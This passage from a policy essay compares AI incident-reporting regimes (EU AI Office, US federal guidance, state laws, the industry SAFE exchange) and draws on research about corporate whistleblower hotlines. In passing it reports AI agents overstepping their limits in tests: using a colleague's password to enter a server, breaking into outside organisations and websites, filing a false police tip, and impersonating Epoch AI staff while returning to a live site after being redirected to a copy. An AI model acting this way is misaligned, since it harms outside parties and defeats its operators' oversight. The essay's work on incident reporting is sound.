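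The AI Office's next step is the best evidence so far for a government channel. The office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies requests for more. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying that the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The office has held enforcement powers only since August, and nobody yet knows what the companies will hand over or whether a court would back the office's reading of the Act. Still, the office can demand a better report when it finds one too thin, whereas the police department in Philadelphia could only complain.

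The Commission has tried to make the first report easier. It has published a template for general-purpose models and states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This may not reassure a company's lawyers much, since the facts in a report can be damaging even if the company admits no fault.

### Washington's wider definition

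*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the US federal arrangements came together in about a week. On October 9, the task force told companies to disclose. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents. The following day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents.

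NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures their operator had imposed to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into acting, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

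These definitions depend on what the agent did, whereas the state laws depend mainly on who got hurt. When an engineer's coding agent used a colleague's password to enter a server unrelated to its task, the agencies would probably call that a control incident, but California's law would not cover it. The Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and Gemini's entry into three companies' websites also look like control incidents. Google had excused Gemini's entry because the model mistook the websites for part of the test. But the agencies' examples of unauthorised actions include exploiting a misconfiguration that a human introduced by mistake, so an honest misunderstanding by the model does not seem to exclude an event from the definition.

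But the practices are voluntary, so a company that skips "Notify Government", the ninth of the ten, breaks no rule. As of early December, the events that US companies are legally required to report almost never happen, and reporting the ones that do happen is optional. The simplest reform would be to put the federal definition into a law with a penalty.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September, GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, published the most detailed plan for closing this gap. The plan, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in US states and the EU, and most of them correspond to something that went wrong in 2026.

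1. Require companies to report near misses. OpenAI's agents had misused Artifactory in May, two months before the breach.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, where a law aimed at released products may not apply.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Hugging Face published its first account without knowing whose agent had broken in.
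5. Specify which data developers must preserve. Anthropic could find a January break-in in August only because the transcripts still existed.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours.
7. Require companies to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The near-miss recommendation would make the most difference. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are about 300 times as frequent as harmful events. The estimate comes from older industries and may be badly off for AI, but at that ratio, an office that accepts reports only of harmful events would learn of roughly one in 300 dangerous events.

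The obvious drawback of requiring near-miss reports is their volume. Anthropic's first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, nearly all of them harmless, which gives some idea of how many reports a loosely worded duty could produce. A near-miss rule therefore needs a severity scale, so that officials hear the same day about an agent entering a stranger's server, while an agent opening the wrong folder is recorded in a quarterly count. No agreed scale exists yet. The three federal agencies ask each company to set its own criteria for now and list severity scores among topics for future work.

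AI companies already allow independent investigations, but on their own terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both let METR examine their incidents. GovAI finds that these voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, including lessons from the Hugging Face breach, but that their limited scope left important questions open. An investigator invited by a company depends on it for access and has a reason to avoid displeasing it. A legal requirement would let someone other than the company decide what the investigator may see. GovAI notes that the EU, despite its powers, does not require an outside investigation after an incident or require developers to share lessons with each other routinely.

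Only the last recommendation is aimed directly at repairs. SB 53 specifies when a company must report but not what it must fix.

### Secrecy and lawsuits

A government channel can leave the public as uninformed as a company channel does. Reports to New York are exempt from the state's public records law, an exemption Bot Mutiny criticised in a headline, and reports to California are exempt from that state's law. As in a company channel, this secrecy hides unrepaired flaws from people who might exploit them and encourages candid reporting.

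From 2027, OES will publish anonymised summaries, which will partly address the problem. But OES will have nothing to summarise if no event meets the threshold. And with so few frontier developers, a summary detailed enough to be useful may also identify the company. Sharing reports in confidence is easier, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could do this over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would help officials in other states, but not a rival developer with the same flaw or a citizen whose data an agent had read.

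Lawsuits are the harder problem. Hoefer describes a candid report as a record of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Engineers trying to prevent the next incident want this information, but so do plaintiffs and prosecutors. The federal government intensified this conflict in October when it embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The task force also warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

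Within about a month, the task force changed course. On November 12 it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Officials reasoned that the existing standards for taking action might discourage companies from sharing information. This amounts to a weak safe harbour, because advice to federal agencies doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. A company's lawyer will also want to know whether a report filed during the 12 months can be used against the company afterward.

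Even the existing protection for companies that share details of cyber threats with the government is insecure. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which provides it, was close to expiring when the task force met, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

A stronger safe harbour would have to be written into law. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a kind of bond, under which developers pay money in at the start and get it back in stages as long as they participate in good faith. The law would need careful drafting, because protecting a report should not excuse the conduct it describes. If a company knowingly runs a dangerous test and reports the result within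 the hour, a victim should still be able to sue over the test. GovAI's preference for a pilot seems sensible given how little anyone knows about what would persuade AI companies to report.

### Who would read the reports

Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that New York's AI office got its first full-time hire in September, less than four months before the law takes effect. An office that size can receive reports, but it would struggle to judge whether a company's account of a model's reasoning was right.

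The federal side has more staff, but experts doubt that it has involved the right people. The task force does not include CISA, the agency with the closest ties to operators of power grids, banks and hospitals. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, cites experts who expect this to cause trouble when the task force needs those operators' help. The omission is odd because CISA co-wrote the incident practices.

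Definitions can also take years to settle, and AI models change a good deal in that time. In criticising a proposed federal framework for AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later the government has still not settled which incidents companies must report.

Policy analysts disagree about how much this matters. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that regulation should start with mandated transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. On that view, a small office that holds companies to published commitments is better than a large one that enforces outdated rules. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues start from a similar position. They read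 SB 53 as a law under which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because the companies have much of the expertise, but can check their claims. They call it a critical first step and add that California will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Gemini case supports this objection, since it became public in 2026 when a newspaper asked about it. A proposed successor to New York's law would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would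 expand AI oversight* (2026). Under such a law, the state would supply the authority and could hire much of the expertise. Governments can also build their own expertise, as the UK AI Security Institute showed when it caught Claude Mythos 5 going beyond the scope of its test.

Many of the people with that expertise will come from the companies, and some will go back. Of the people who worked on Carnegie's report, for example, one writer has since joined OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser is now at OpenAI. None of this implies that anyone behaved badly, and an office that refused to hire people with industry ties would understand fewer of the reports it received. But an official who may later want a job at a company has a reason to read its reports generously. Waiting periods before such moves would reduce the risk, but would also make the government job less attractive to the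 people it most needs.

### An owner that learns and punishes

The powers that make a government channel attractive also give people a reason not to confide in it. Wei and Heim noted that people reporting incidents may trust an agency more if it has no regulatory powers. The FAA's failed attempt to run its own channel for pilots supports this view.

Existing channels differ in how far they separate receiving reports from enforcement. The AI Office receives reports, investigates and can fine, so a developer must report to a body that could penalise it. NIST sets standards and does not punish anyone, which makes it the least threatening recipient among the federal agencies, but it also cannot require anyone to report. California and New York have split the roles between an office that receives reports and an attorney general who enforces the law. This resembles the separation Wei and Heim describe,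 but in California OES may pass reports to other state agencies. For the split to reassure a company's lawyers, a safe harbour would have to bind the attorney general as well as the office that receives the report.

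## The case for a neutral body or a shared industry exchange

Even where a state gives reporting and enforcement to separate offices, a company's lawyers may doubt that those offices will keep information from each other. Supporters of a neutral owner would therefore give the channel to a body that did not build the AI system and cannot punish the company that did.

Companies would risk less by reporting to a neutral body or shared exchange, which could also pass lessons from one company to others. Irregular ran both the tests in which Claude broke into real organisations and the test in which Gemini entered three companies' websites. If Google had reported the Gemini episode to a shared exchange in May, Anthropic might have checked its own tests well before July.

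Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that without good official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. A neutral owner of the reporting channel could also publish the lesson from a report without permission from the company involved.

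Some dangers have no company channel. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads on its own from device to device. The developer of such a model has no logs of what it does on someone else's computer, and New York's law applies only to developers of the largest models.

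Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, find that when several developers' models share a flaw, outside researchers often tell just one developer, or nobody. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route each report to everyone affected.

### A public hub without enforcement powers

In *Message Incoming*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) urged Congress to create a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports. Robusto argued for the same hub on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*.

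NIST would run the hub, since it regulates nobody and already maintains a national database of software vulnerabilities. The hub would take reports from companies, researchers, employees and the public about events that caused harm and situations that plausibly could. The reporting form would allow plenty of detail but require very little, so a company could report a failure without exposing sensitive information about its model. People filing reports could choose to share their names only with the hub's staff.

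Robusto wants Congress to write the hub into law, because a statute can guarantee confidentiality and make the hub more likely to survive. Croxton and colleagues estimate the cost at $10–25 million a year. The upper figure is about a third of the 2024 funding for the government's mandatory scheme for reporting cyber incidents.

The hub could give companies earlier or fuller access to everyone else's reports, but only as long as they let it share redacted versions of their own. This incentive depends on how many others have already reported, so it is weakest at the start, when the hub most needs contributors.

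The hub would also be closer to law enforcement than its location at NIST implies. Croxton and colleagues suggest that its staff might share incidents with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court. They want steps to minimise retribution against organisations that volunteer information, but don't specify any. They also expect reporting to win companies favour with enforcement agencies, but those agencies would have to know who reported, so a company could not gain that favour while keeping its report completely confidential.

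The federal government still had no central database at the end of 2025. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA set up a voluntary channel that resembles the hub in some ways, since it accepts near misses and adds no penalties. But the agencies created it through guidance, which cannot provide the statutory confidentiality that Robusto wanted. They also wrote the guidance for companies that train and test agents, not for worried employees or the public.

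### CSET's hybrid

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Lee Dixon and Frase (2024) doubt that voluntary reports would be enough. Their design for CSET would legally require organisations to report certain incidents, and would add a voluntary channel for other incidents and a citizen channel for the public, journalists and watchdog groups. All reports would go to an independent external body, and a central authority would set the minimum information each must contain. Without such a standard, agencies would collect data that nobody could combine, as happened when US states adopted different lists of reportable hospital errors.

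Between 1998 and 2003, New York State's mandatory reporting system recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state, fewer than one for every 60 events in the mandatory system.

However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of the mandate, because the voluntary system covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. The Joint Commission, which ran the voluntary system, also accredits hospitals, so hospitals that volunteered reports were reporting to the body that judged whether they met professional standards. The figures show that hospitals volunteer little to their accreditor, but not how much they would tell a body with no power over them.

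Between 2016 and 2021, the US highway safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. It then ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes, and recorded 522 in less than two years. The first figure counts investigations and the second counts reports, and more of these cars were on the road by then, but the increase is so large that the order probably explains much of it.

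CSET proposes adding an independent board, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate serious incidents. The board would look for causes and recommend changes, and AI developers would have to build systems that record the data investigators need, much as aircraft carry flight recorders. The board could remain neutral if another agency handled penalties. The hybrid system would still need someone to penalize organizations that fail to make legally required reports, even if that enforcer never reads the voluntary ones.

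Much depends on what a reporting duty covers. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Reporting the Hugging Face breach would probably have been voluntary, since the breach fell below California's threshold.

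### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The industry's proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. By August 4 the alliance had grown from about two dozen members to more than 120, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). That day the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, published the SAFE draft for comment. Its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other alliance members.

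Members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. They would also have to report certain near misses and preserve the prompts, agent activity records and credentials involved. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes one rule: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." That rule would have settled the dispute over Gemini by requiring Google to report the event regardless of the model's intent.

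SAFE focuses on security, so in one respect it is narrower than the federal definition of a control incident. It might not cover Claude's visa applications or its false police tip, which went through forms open to anyone.

Cybersecurity Dive and Axios describe these deadlines:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
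| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial report in confidence |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

The 90-day update is a strength because SB 53 sets no deadline for repairs. The 30-day report is less firm than it looks because it would be subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company facing a lawsuit can usually cite a legal constraint.

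SAFE would analyse the confidential reports, look for failures that recur across companies, and recommend controls. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Companies would keep their existing legal duties to regulators.

The question of who would own SAFE has changed since the draft appeared. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed the alliance. Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation on September 2, and Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) reports that the organisations describe the foundation as a neutral home. The draft proposes independent governance so that no single vendor or industry segment controls the findings.

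The transfer addresses Nvidia's control but leaves the industry in control. Several members sell security products and could profit from the security controls SAFE recommends. Others, including Microsoft and Mistral, develop AI models. The alliance also campaigns for open models, which puts it in a commercial dispute with developers of closed ones. These interests matter most when someone has to interpret the evidence. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, wants cybersecurity experts to examine agents' records after an accident, but many of those experts work for companies with products to sell or for rival developers.

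OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members when the alliance moved, according to The Stack, and Google had not joined by early August. These three companies' models caused most of the incidents that prompted the proposal. In September the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a current request for comments, so nobody could yet judge the draft by the reports it received or the repairs it led to.

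### No counterpart to NASA

SAFE's designers modelled it on ASRS. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, once clipped the corner of restricted airspace over California because another radio call had blocked part of the controller's instruction. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he explains that he reported the mistake to ASRS because the report went to NASA, a public institution with no power to penalise him and no commercial stake in the outcome.

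Accascina objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Participating organisations would run the exchange, and the draft includes no international public institution. He worries that companies close to the leading AI markets will define incidents around their own concerns, and that their categories will be hard to change once the pilot phase ends. He cites the precedent of the body that coordinates internet names and addresses, whose private-sector leadership took from 1998 to 2016 to gain broad international legitimacy.

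The objection is right, but his remedy only partly meets it. He would invite bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations to help define incidents, design tests and spread the lessons, without giving them a veto or access to confidential reports. That would involve people from outside the industry, but the industry's exchange would still hold the reports, and he was willing to file his own report because NASA would hold it. A public body that received the reports itself and gave SAFE's members only versions without identifying details would be closer to NASA's system.

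His rule on publication, "reports confidential, lessons public", is more useful. Exceptions would be narrow, documented, temporary and open to review. The company involved could correct errors and warn of specific dangers, such as an unrepaired flaw, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe. The rule would close the gap in SAFE's 30-day deadline and help people outside the membership, who may be running the same models with the same weaknesses.

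### What an AI company could be offered

Accascina's prompt report gave him limited protection from a penalty for an inadvertent violation. The FAA could offer this because it could otherwise have penalised him. No breakout has yet clearly fallen under the state laws, so AI regulators have much less to waive, and a promise not to fine a company for a breakout would be worth little.

Lawsuits and bad publicity are the larger threats, and a neutral body cannot remove either. SAFE has no formal safe harbour, and its supporters are relying on the habit of sharing threat information in cybersecurity. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But he was describing organisations that were interested in joining, and the developers with the most to report had stayed out.

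The comparison with cybersecurity is also weak because a company that shares threat information usually describes what an attacker did to it, whereas a SAFE report would often describe what the company's own product did to someone else. Even with the easier kind of sharing, Lee Dixon and Frase note that organisations were unsure what they could share and whether sharing was lawful, and that the US government has since moved towards mandatory reporting of cyber incidents.

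A legislature could offer more by capping a company's liability for incidents it reports promptly, but that would take compensation away from victims. One reader of Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores, doubted that lawmakers or voters would accept such a deal after a summer of AI systems escaping from tests. The White House task force's later advice to limit regulatory liability for 12 months shows that officials will offer something, but regulatory relief is easier to grant because it takes nothing from victims.

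A law that protected only the report, and not the conduct it describes, seems easier to pass than a cap on liability. But it would be worth less to a company, because a court could still order the company to hand over its agents' records.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, doubts that broad disclosure mandates are worthwhile. He told Bloomberg Government that they can burden developers, collect information nobody needs and "sometimes they can backfire". He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also warned that reporting could expose companies to litigation, which would make a proposed federal database unlikely to be adopted.

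Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society answers that a well-designed system would reduce the risk of litigation. Companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. A company that took part in shared monitoring, learned from other companies' incidents and made improvements has documents to prove it.

Jeanmarie is right about companies that make the repair. But the same documents would hurt a company that reported a fault and didn't fix it, because they would prove that it knew. A few days after an incident, a company's lawyers can't be sure whether it will fix the fault. The public would benefit because a warning from the exchange would make neglect legally riskier, but that risk also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against joining. Thierer's narrower focus would reduce the paperwork, but if it meant waiting for serious harm, it would repeat the problem with SB 53.

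Insurers might supply part of the missing incentive. Hoefer expects them to learn from incident records which controls reduce risk. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when nobody else was testing whether new electrical devices would cause fires. Insurers could require developers to join an exchange as a condition of cover without waiting for legislation, although the largest developers may be rich enough to do without insurance.

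### Events that nobody else can see

Flores pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong airspace whether or not the pilot reports it, while an outside body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence cannot see incidents they don't report. He asked what SAFE could offer. Accascina replied that it would at least provide "a common system of record, rather than no system at all". That is true, but it gives companies no reason to add to the record.

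A company that cared only about its own costs would report an incident when

cost of reporting − benefit of reporting < chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and bad press, access to the exchange's data is worth $2 million, and being caught after staying silent would cost $40 million. Reporting makes financial sense only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. A law that raised the cost of being caught to $80 million would lower that threshold to 10%. But if the chance of exposure is 2%, that cost would have to exceed $400 million to make reporting worthwhile, and California's maximum penalty of $1 million makes almost no difference. A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to $2 million would make reporting the better choice whenever there is any chance of exposure.

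These figures are invented, and companies don't always calculate this way. Anthropic, for example, told two organisations about break-ins that neither had noticed. Still, the relation shows why penalties alone work badly for hidden events, and why supporters of neutral channels care so much about safe harbours. The other solution is to make exposure more likely.

An exchange with a broad membership could do that when an incident reaches beyond the company. Neely describes a case from October 2026 in which Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, they worked out that it was a copy and twice returned to the real site. Both organisations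 published accounts on the same day in November. Neely thinks both were open because each was certain the other would publish.

That is only one case, and both organisations could improve their reputations by being candid. But it suggests a better answer to Flores than the one Accascina gave. SAFE's draft invites cloud providers, tool makers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part alongside AI developers. Each might see an incident from its own side, as Hugging Face did in July. A developer that knew its victim, its cloud provider and its testing contractor were all members would have to assume one of them might report first.

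This doesn't work for an incident that never leaves the company. When the engineer's coding agent uses a colleague's password to enter an internal server, no outside victim or cloud provider is likely to notice. The chance of exposure then depends almost entirely on the engineer and whether she would rather tell an outsider than her employer.

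## Do employees report more to an outsider? Evidence from corporate hotlines

The closest evidence on the engineer's choice comes from corporate hotlines for reporting fraud and harassment. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) requires every listed company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, to give employees a way to report accounting concerns anonymously. The law does not specify who should answer the calls. Some companies use their own staff and others hire a contractor, so researchers can study whether who answers affects employees' willingness to report.

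Most compliance professionals would expect employees to report more to an outside contractor, because the caller avoids colleagues and the person who answers has no boss to protect. In *Are organizations hindering employee whistleblowing?* (Journal of Accountancy, 2014), accounting professors Janet Samuels and Kelly Richmond Pope note that third-party hotlines are considered best practice, but explain why they may discourage employees from reporting.

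### Experiments with opposite results

Samuels had helped run the experiments behind that warning. In *An examination of the effects of procedural safeguards on intentions*, Kaplan, Pany and colleagues (2009) first compared two anonymous hotlines, one with strong safeguards, including an outside administrator, and one with weaker safeguards and an in-house administrator. The researchers expected people to be more willing to report fraud to the hotline with strong safeguards, but participants were more willing to report it to the other. Because the hotlines differed in several ways, the team ran another experiment that varied only the administrator. Participants were again more willing to report to the in-house line. This is a stronger result than finding no benefit from an outsider, but the researchers conclude only that an outside line "may not increase fraud reporting".

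Gao, Greenberg and Wong-On-Wing (2015) found that lower-level employees were more willing to report wrongdoing through a channel run by an outsider. The study varied who ran the channel, whether other people had also seen the wrongdoing, and how powerful the wrongdoer was. The outside channel also weakened the bystander effect, which is the tendency to stay silent when others have seen the same thing and could report it. That could matter in any team where a dozen people can read the same log.

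*Corporate whistleblowing systems in the digital era*, a doctoral thesis by Rahmatdi (2023), reviews this research and adds an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2013). They revisited Kaplan's question and also found that an outside hotline encouraged more reporting. Two of the three teams therefore favour an outside hotline, but the reasons for the disagreement are more useful than the count.

### What might explain the disagreement

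The experiments' participants held different positions at work. According to Rahmatdi, Kaplan's participants were MBA students, and the company's human resources department ran the in-house line. Samuels and Pope describe the participants as more than 90 managers, and both could be right if the students also held management jobs. They were probably closer to management than the employees in Gao's study. A manager may see human resources staff as colleagues who will handle a complaint properly, while a junior employee accusing her superior may see them as the people who would process her dismissal. Rahmatdi says lower-level employees prefer an outside line because the risk of retaliation is lower.

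Both of Kaplan's hotlines were also anonymous. If callers believed that promise, the contractor gave them little extra protection, and they still had to confide in a stranger. An outsider helps more when callers fear that their employer will try to identify them, which can be a reasonable fear. Sherron Watkins, who wrote an anonymous report about Enron's accounts, said that the chief executive tried to fire her after working out that she was the author.

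A company's history probably matters for the same reason. In a later study that Rahmatdi cites, Kaplan and colleagues found that an anonymous channel worked better where an earlier whistleblower had given their name and suffered for it. An outside line may likewise attract more reports at a company with a record of retaliation than at one where people trust their managers. If so, the experiments' results could all be correct for the situations they described.

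Samuels and Pope offer another explanation, which is that employees prefer to report wrongdoing within their own organisation and see a contractor's hotline as outside it, even though the reports go back to the company. If so, the contractor's disadvantage comes mostly from how the hotline is presented. A company could reduce it by telling staff that the hotline is its preferred channel and by putting its own name on it.

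A reporting line's name may matter a good deal. Samuels and Pope cite research by the Ethical Leadership Group that compared how often employees called lines with different names. For every 1,000 staff, a "Help Line" or "Open Line" took about 23 calls annually, but a "Hotline" or "Alert Line" took only about four. The comparison exaggerates the effect on reports of danger, because a help line also attracts questions from people who have nothing to report. Companies that choose friendlier names may also be friendlier in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. Still, an outside owner that gave its AI channel a name suggesting catastrophe might well discourage engineers from reporting near misses.

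### What people say they will do

All of these experiments measured intentions to report. Typically, participants read about wrongdoing, imagine that they work at the organisation, and rate how likely they would be to report it. This method is quick and inexpensive, and it lets researchers change one feature of a hotline while holding the others constant, which is almost impossible in a real company. But participants risk nothing by saying they would report a boss.

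Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, advise researchers to distinguish the intention to report from the act of reporting. They cite a 2005 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier studies and found that the two do not necessarily have the same predictors. A feature that reliably makes people say they would report could therefore have no effect on whether they do. The meta-analysis had little evidence on real behaviour, with only two to six studies behind each finding. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, explains that researchers use hypothetical questions and student samples because they struggle to get data on actual whistleblowers.

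*Good intentions aren't good enough*, a study of sexual harassment, suggests how large the gap between intending to report and reporting can be. When asked whether they intended to report harassment, 64% of participants chose one of the top three points on a seven-point scale. Harassment then took place during a team exercise, and only 26% of those who had said they would report it did so at the first opportunity.

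If an outside hotline raised the number of people willing to report from 64 to 74, and 26% of them still followed through, it would produce two or three more prompt reports. Even that estimate may be too high, since people who are willing only because an outsider runs the hotline are probably the least determined.

Anonymity is a useful comparison because researchers have both asked people whether they want it and measured whether it increases reporting. Employees consistently say they want it. In a survey of 282 accounting employees in Barbados that Rahmatdi cites, 63.8% preferred an anonymous channel. But in the laboratory experiment in *Influences on Students' Decisions to Report Cheating*, students were about as likely to report a cheat through a named channel as through an anonymous one. Rewarding students for their group's test scores rather than their own did raise reporting. The experiment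 is weak evidence about employees, because reporting rates were high throughout, which may have left little room for anonymity to raise them, and a student who reports a classmate isn't risking a salary. Still, it is a good reason not to use stated preferences for a channel to predict how many people will use it.

### Outside operators, inside owners

Companies have largely chosen outside hotlines without waiting for experiments. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) studied nearly 250 US companies and found that more than 90% outsourced their hotlines. He contrasts this with 1999 advice from the management scholar Linda Treviño and colleagues, who recommended against using outsiders either to take reports or to investigate them. Soltes suggests that companies had either ignored the research or moved beyond it in practice.

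Outsourcing is less common in a wider range of organisations. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) surveyed their members around the world in December 2022 and January 2023 and received 1,600 responses. Three quarters of the respondents worked for organisations with a hotline. ACFE and The IIA's *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program* gives their answers on who ran it and how well they thought it worked:

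| Who runs the hotline | Share of hotlines | Rated very or extremely effective |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's staff only | 41% | 39% |
| Staff together with an outside firm | 43% | 47% |
| An outside firm only | 11% | 54% |

The remaining 5% of respondents did not know. So an outside firm was involved in 54% of these hotlines, compared with over 90% in Soltes's sample. One likely reason for the gap is that the survey covered organisations worldwide, while Soltes looked only at US companies, which SOX requires to offer anonymity if they are listed.

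Very few of these organisations have given up ownership of the channel. ACFE and The IIA write that even when an outside firm runs the hotline, someone inside the organisation must oversee it. Respondents most often named internal audit as an overseer (42%), followed by the compliance department and the audit committee (36% each). Some 13% said an outside party had a role in oversight, but respondents could name more than one overseer, so many of these organisations probably share the job.

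Outsiders therefore often operate corporate hotlines but rarely own them, which limits how far the hotline research applies to AI reporting. Kaplan and Gao disagreed about whether employees prefer reporting to a contractor over a colleague. Neither experiment offered people a channel whose owner could withhold the report from their employer, publish its lessons, or pursue the matter after the company had closed it. An employee who distrusts a contractor because the company pays it might have more trust in a body that the company doesn't control. She might also trust it less, since Samuels and Pope found that employees are already hesitant about a contractor that only looks like an outsider.

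Companies seem to have followed part of Treviño's advice. She and her colleagues wanted companies to keep both reporting and investigation in-house, and most of the companies Soltes studied hired outsiders to answer the hotline but investigated reports themselves. The law encourages this division. SOX makes the company's own audit committee responsible for complaint procedures, and a 2019 EU directive requires companies with at least 50 employees to set up internal channels. A company can hire outsiders to help it meet these duties, but it remains responsible for them.

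The effectiveness ratings in the table seem to favour outsiders, but they are opinions, and many of the raters helped to run or oversee the hotlines in question. Organisations that hire an outside firm may also spend more on everything else. Hotlines at organisations with a dedicated fraud department had a similar advantage, with 53% rated very or extremely effective compared with 35% elsewhere. In response to an open question about what makes a hotline succeed, only 9% of respondents mentioned independence. Anonymity came up in 27% of answers, while awareness of the hotline, follow-up and protection from retaliation each came up in 25%.

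### Calling the hotlines

Soltes also tested whether the hotlines worked. He sent each company four inquiries, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Each described possible misconduct and asked what to do about it. Because the question called for a reply, Soltes could see part of a response that normally stays inside the company.

*Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) reported mixed results. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line, an email address that bounced messages, or a link to the wrong web page. Soltes found twelve kinds of obstacle, some of which would have stopped a report altogether. But about 90% of the companies replied promptly. They were as likely to answer the inquiries about harassment and discrimination as the ones about accounting and bribery, although SOX requires a channel only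 for accounting and auditing concerns.

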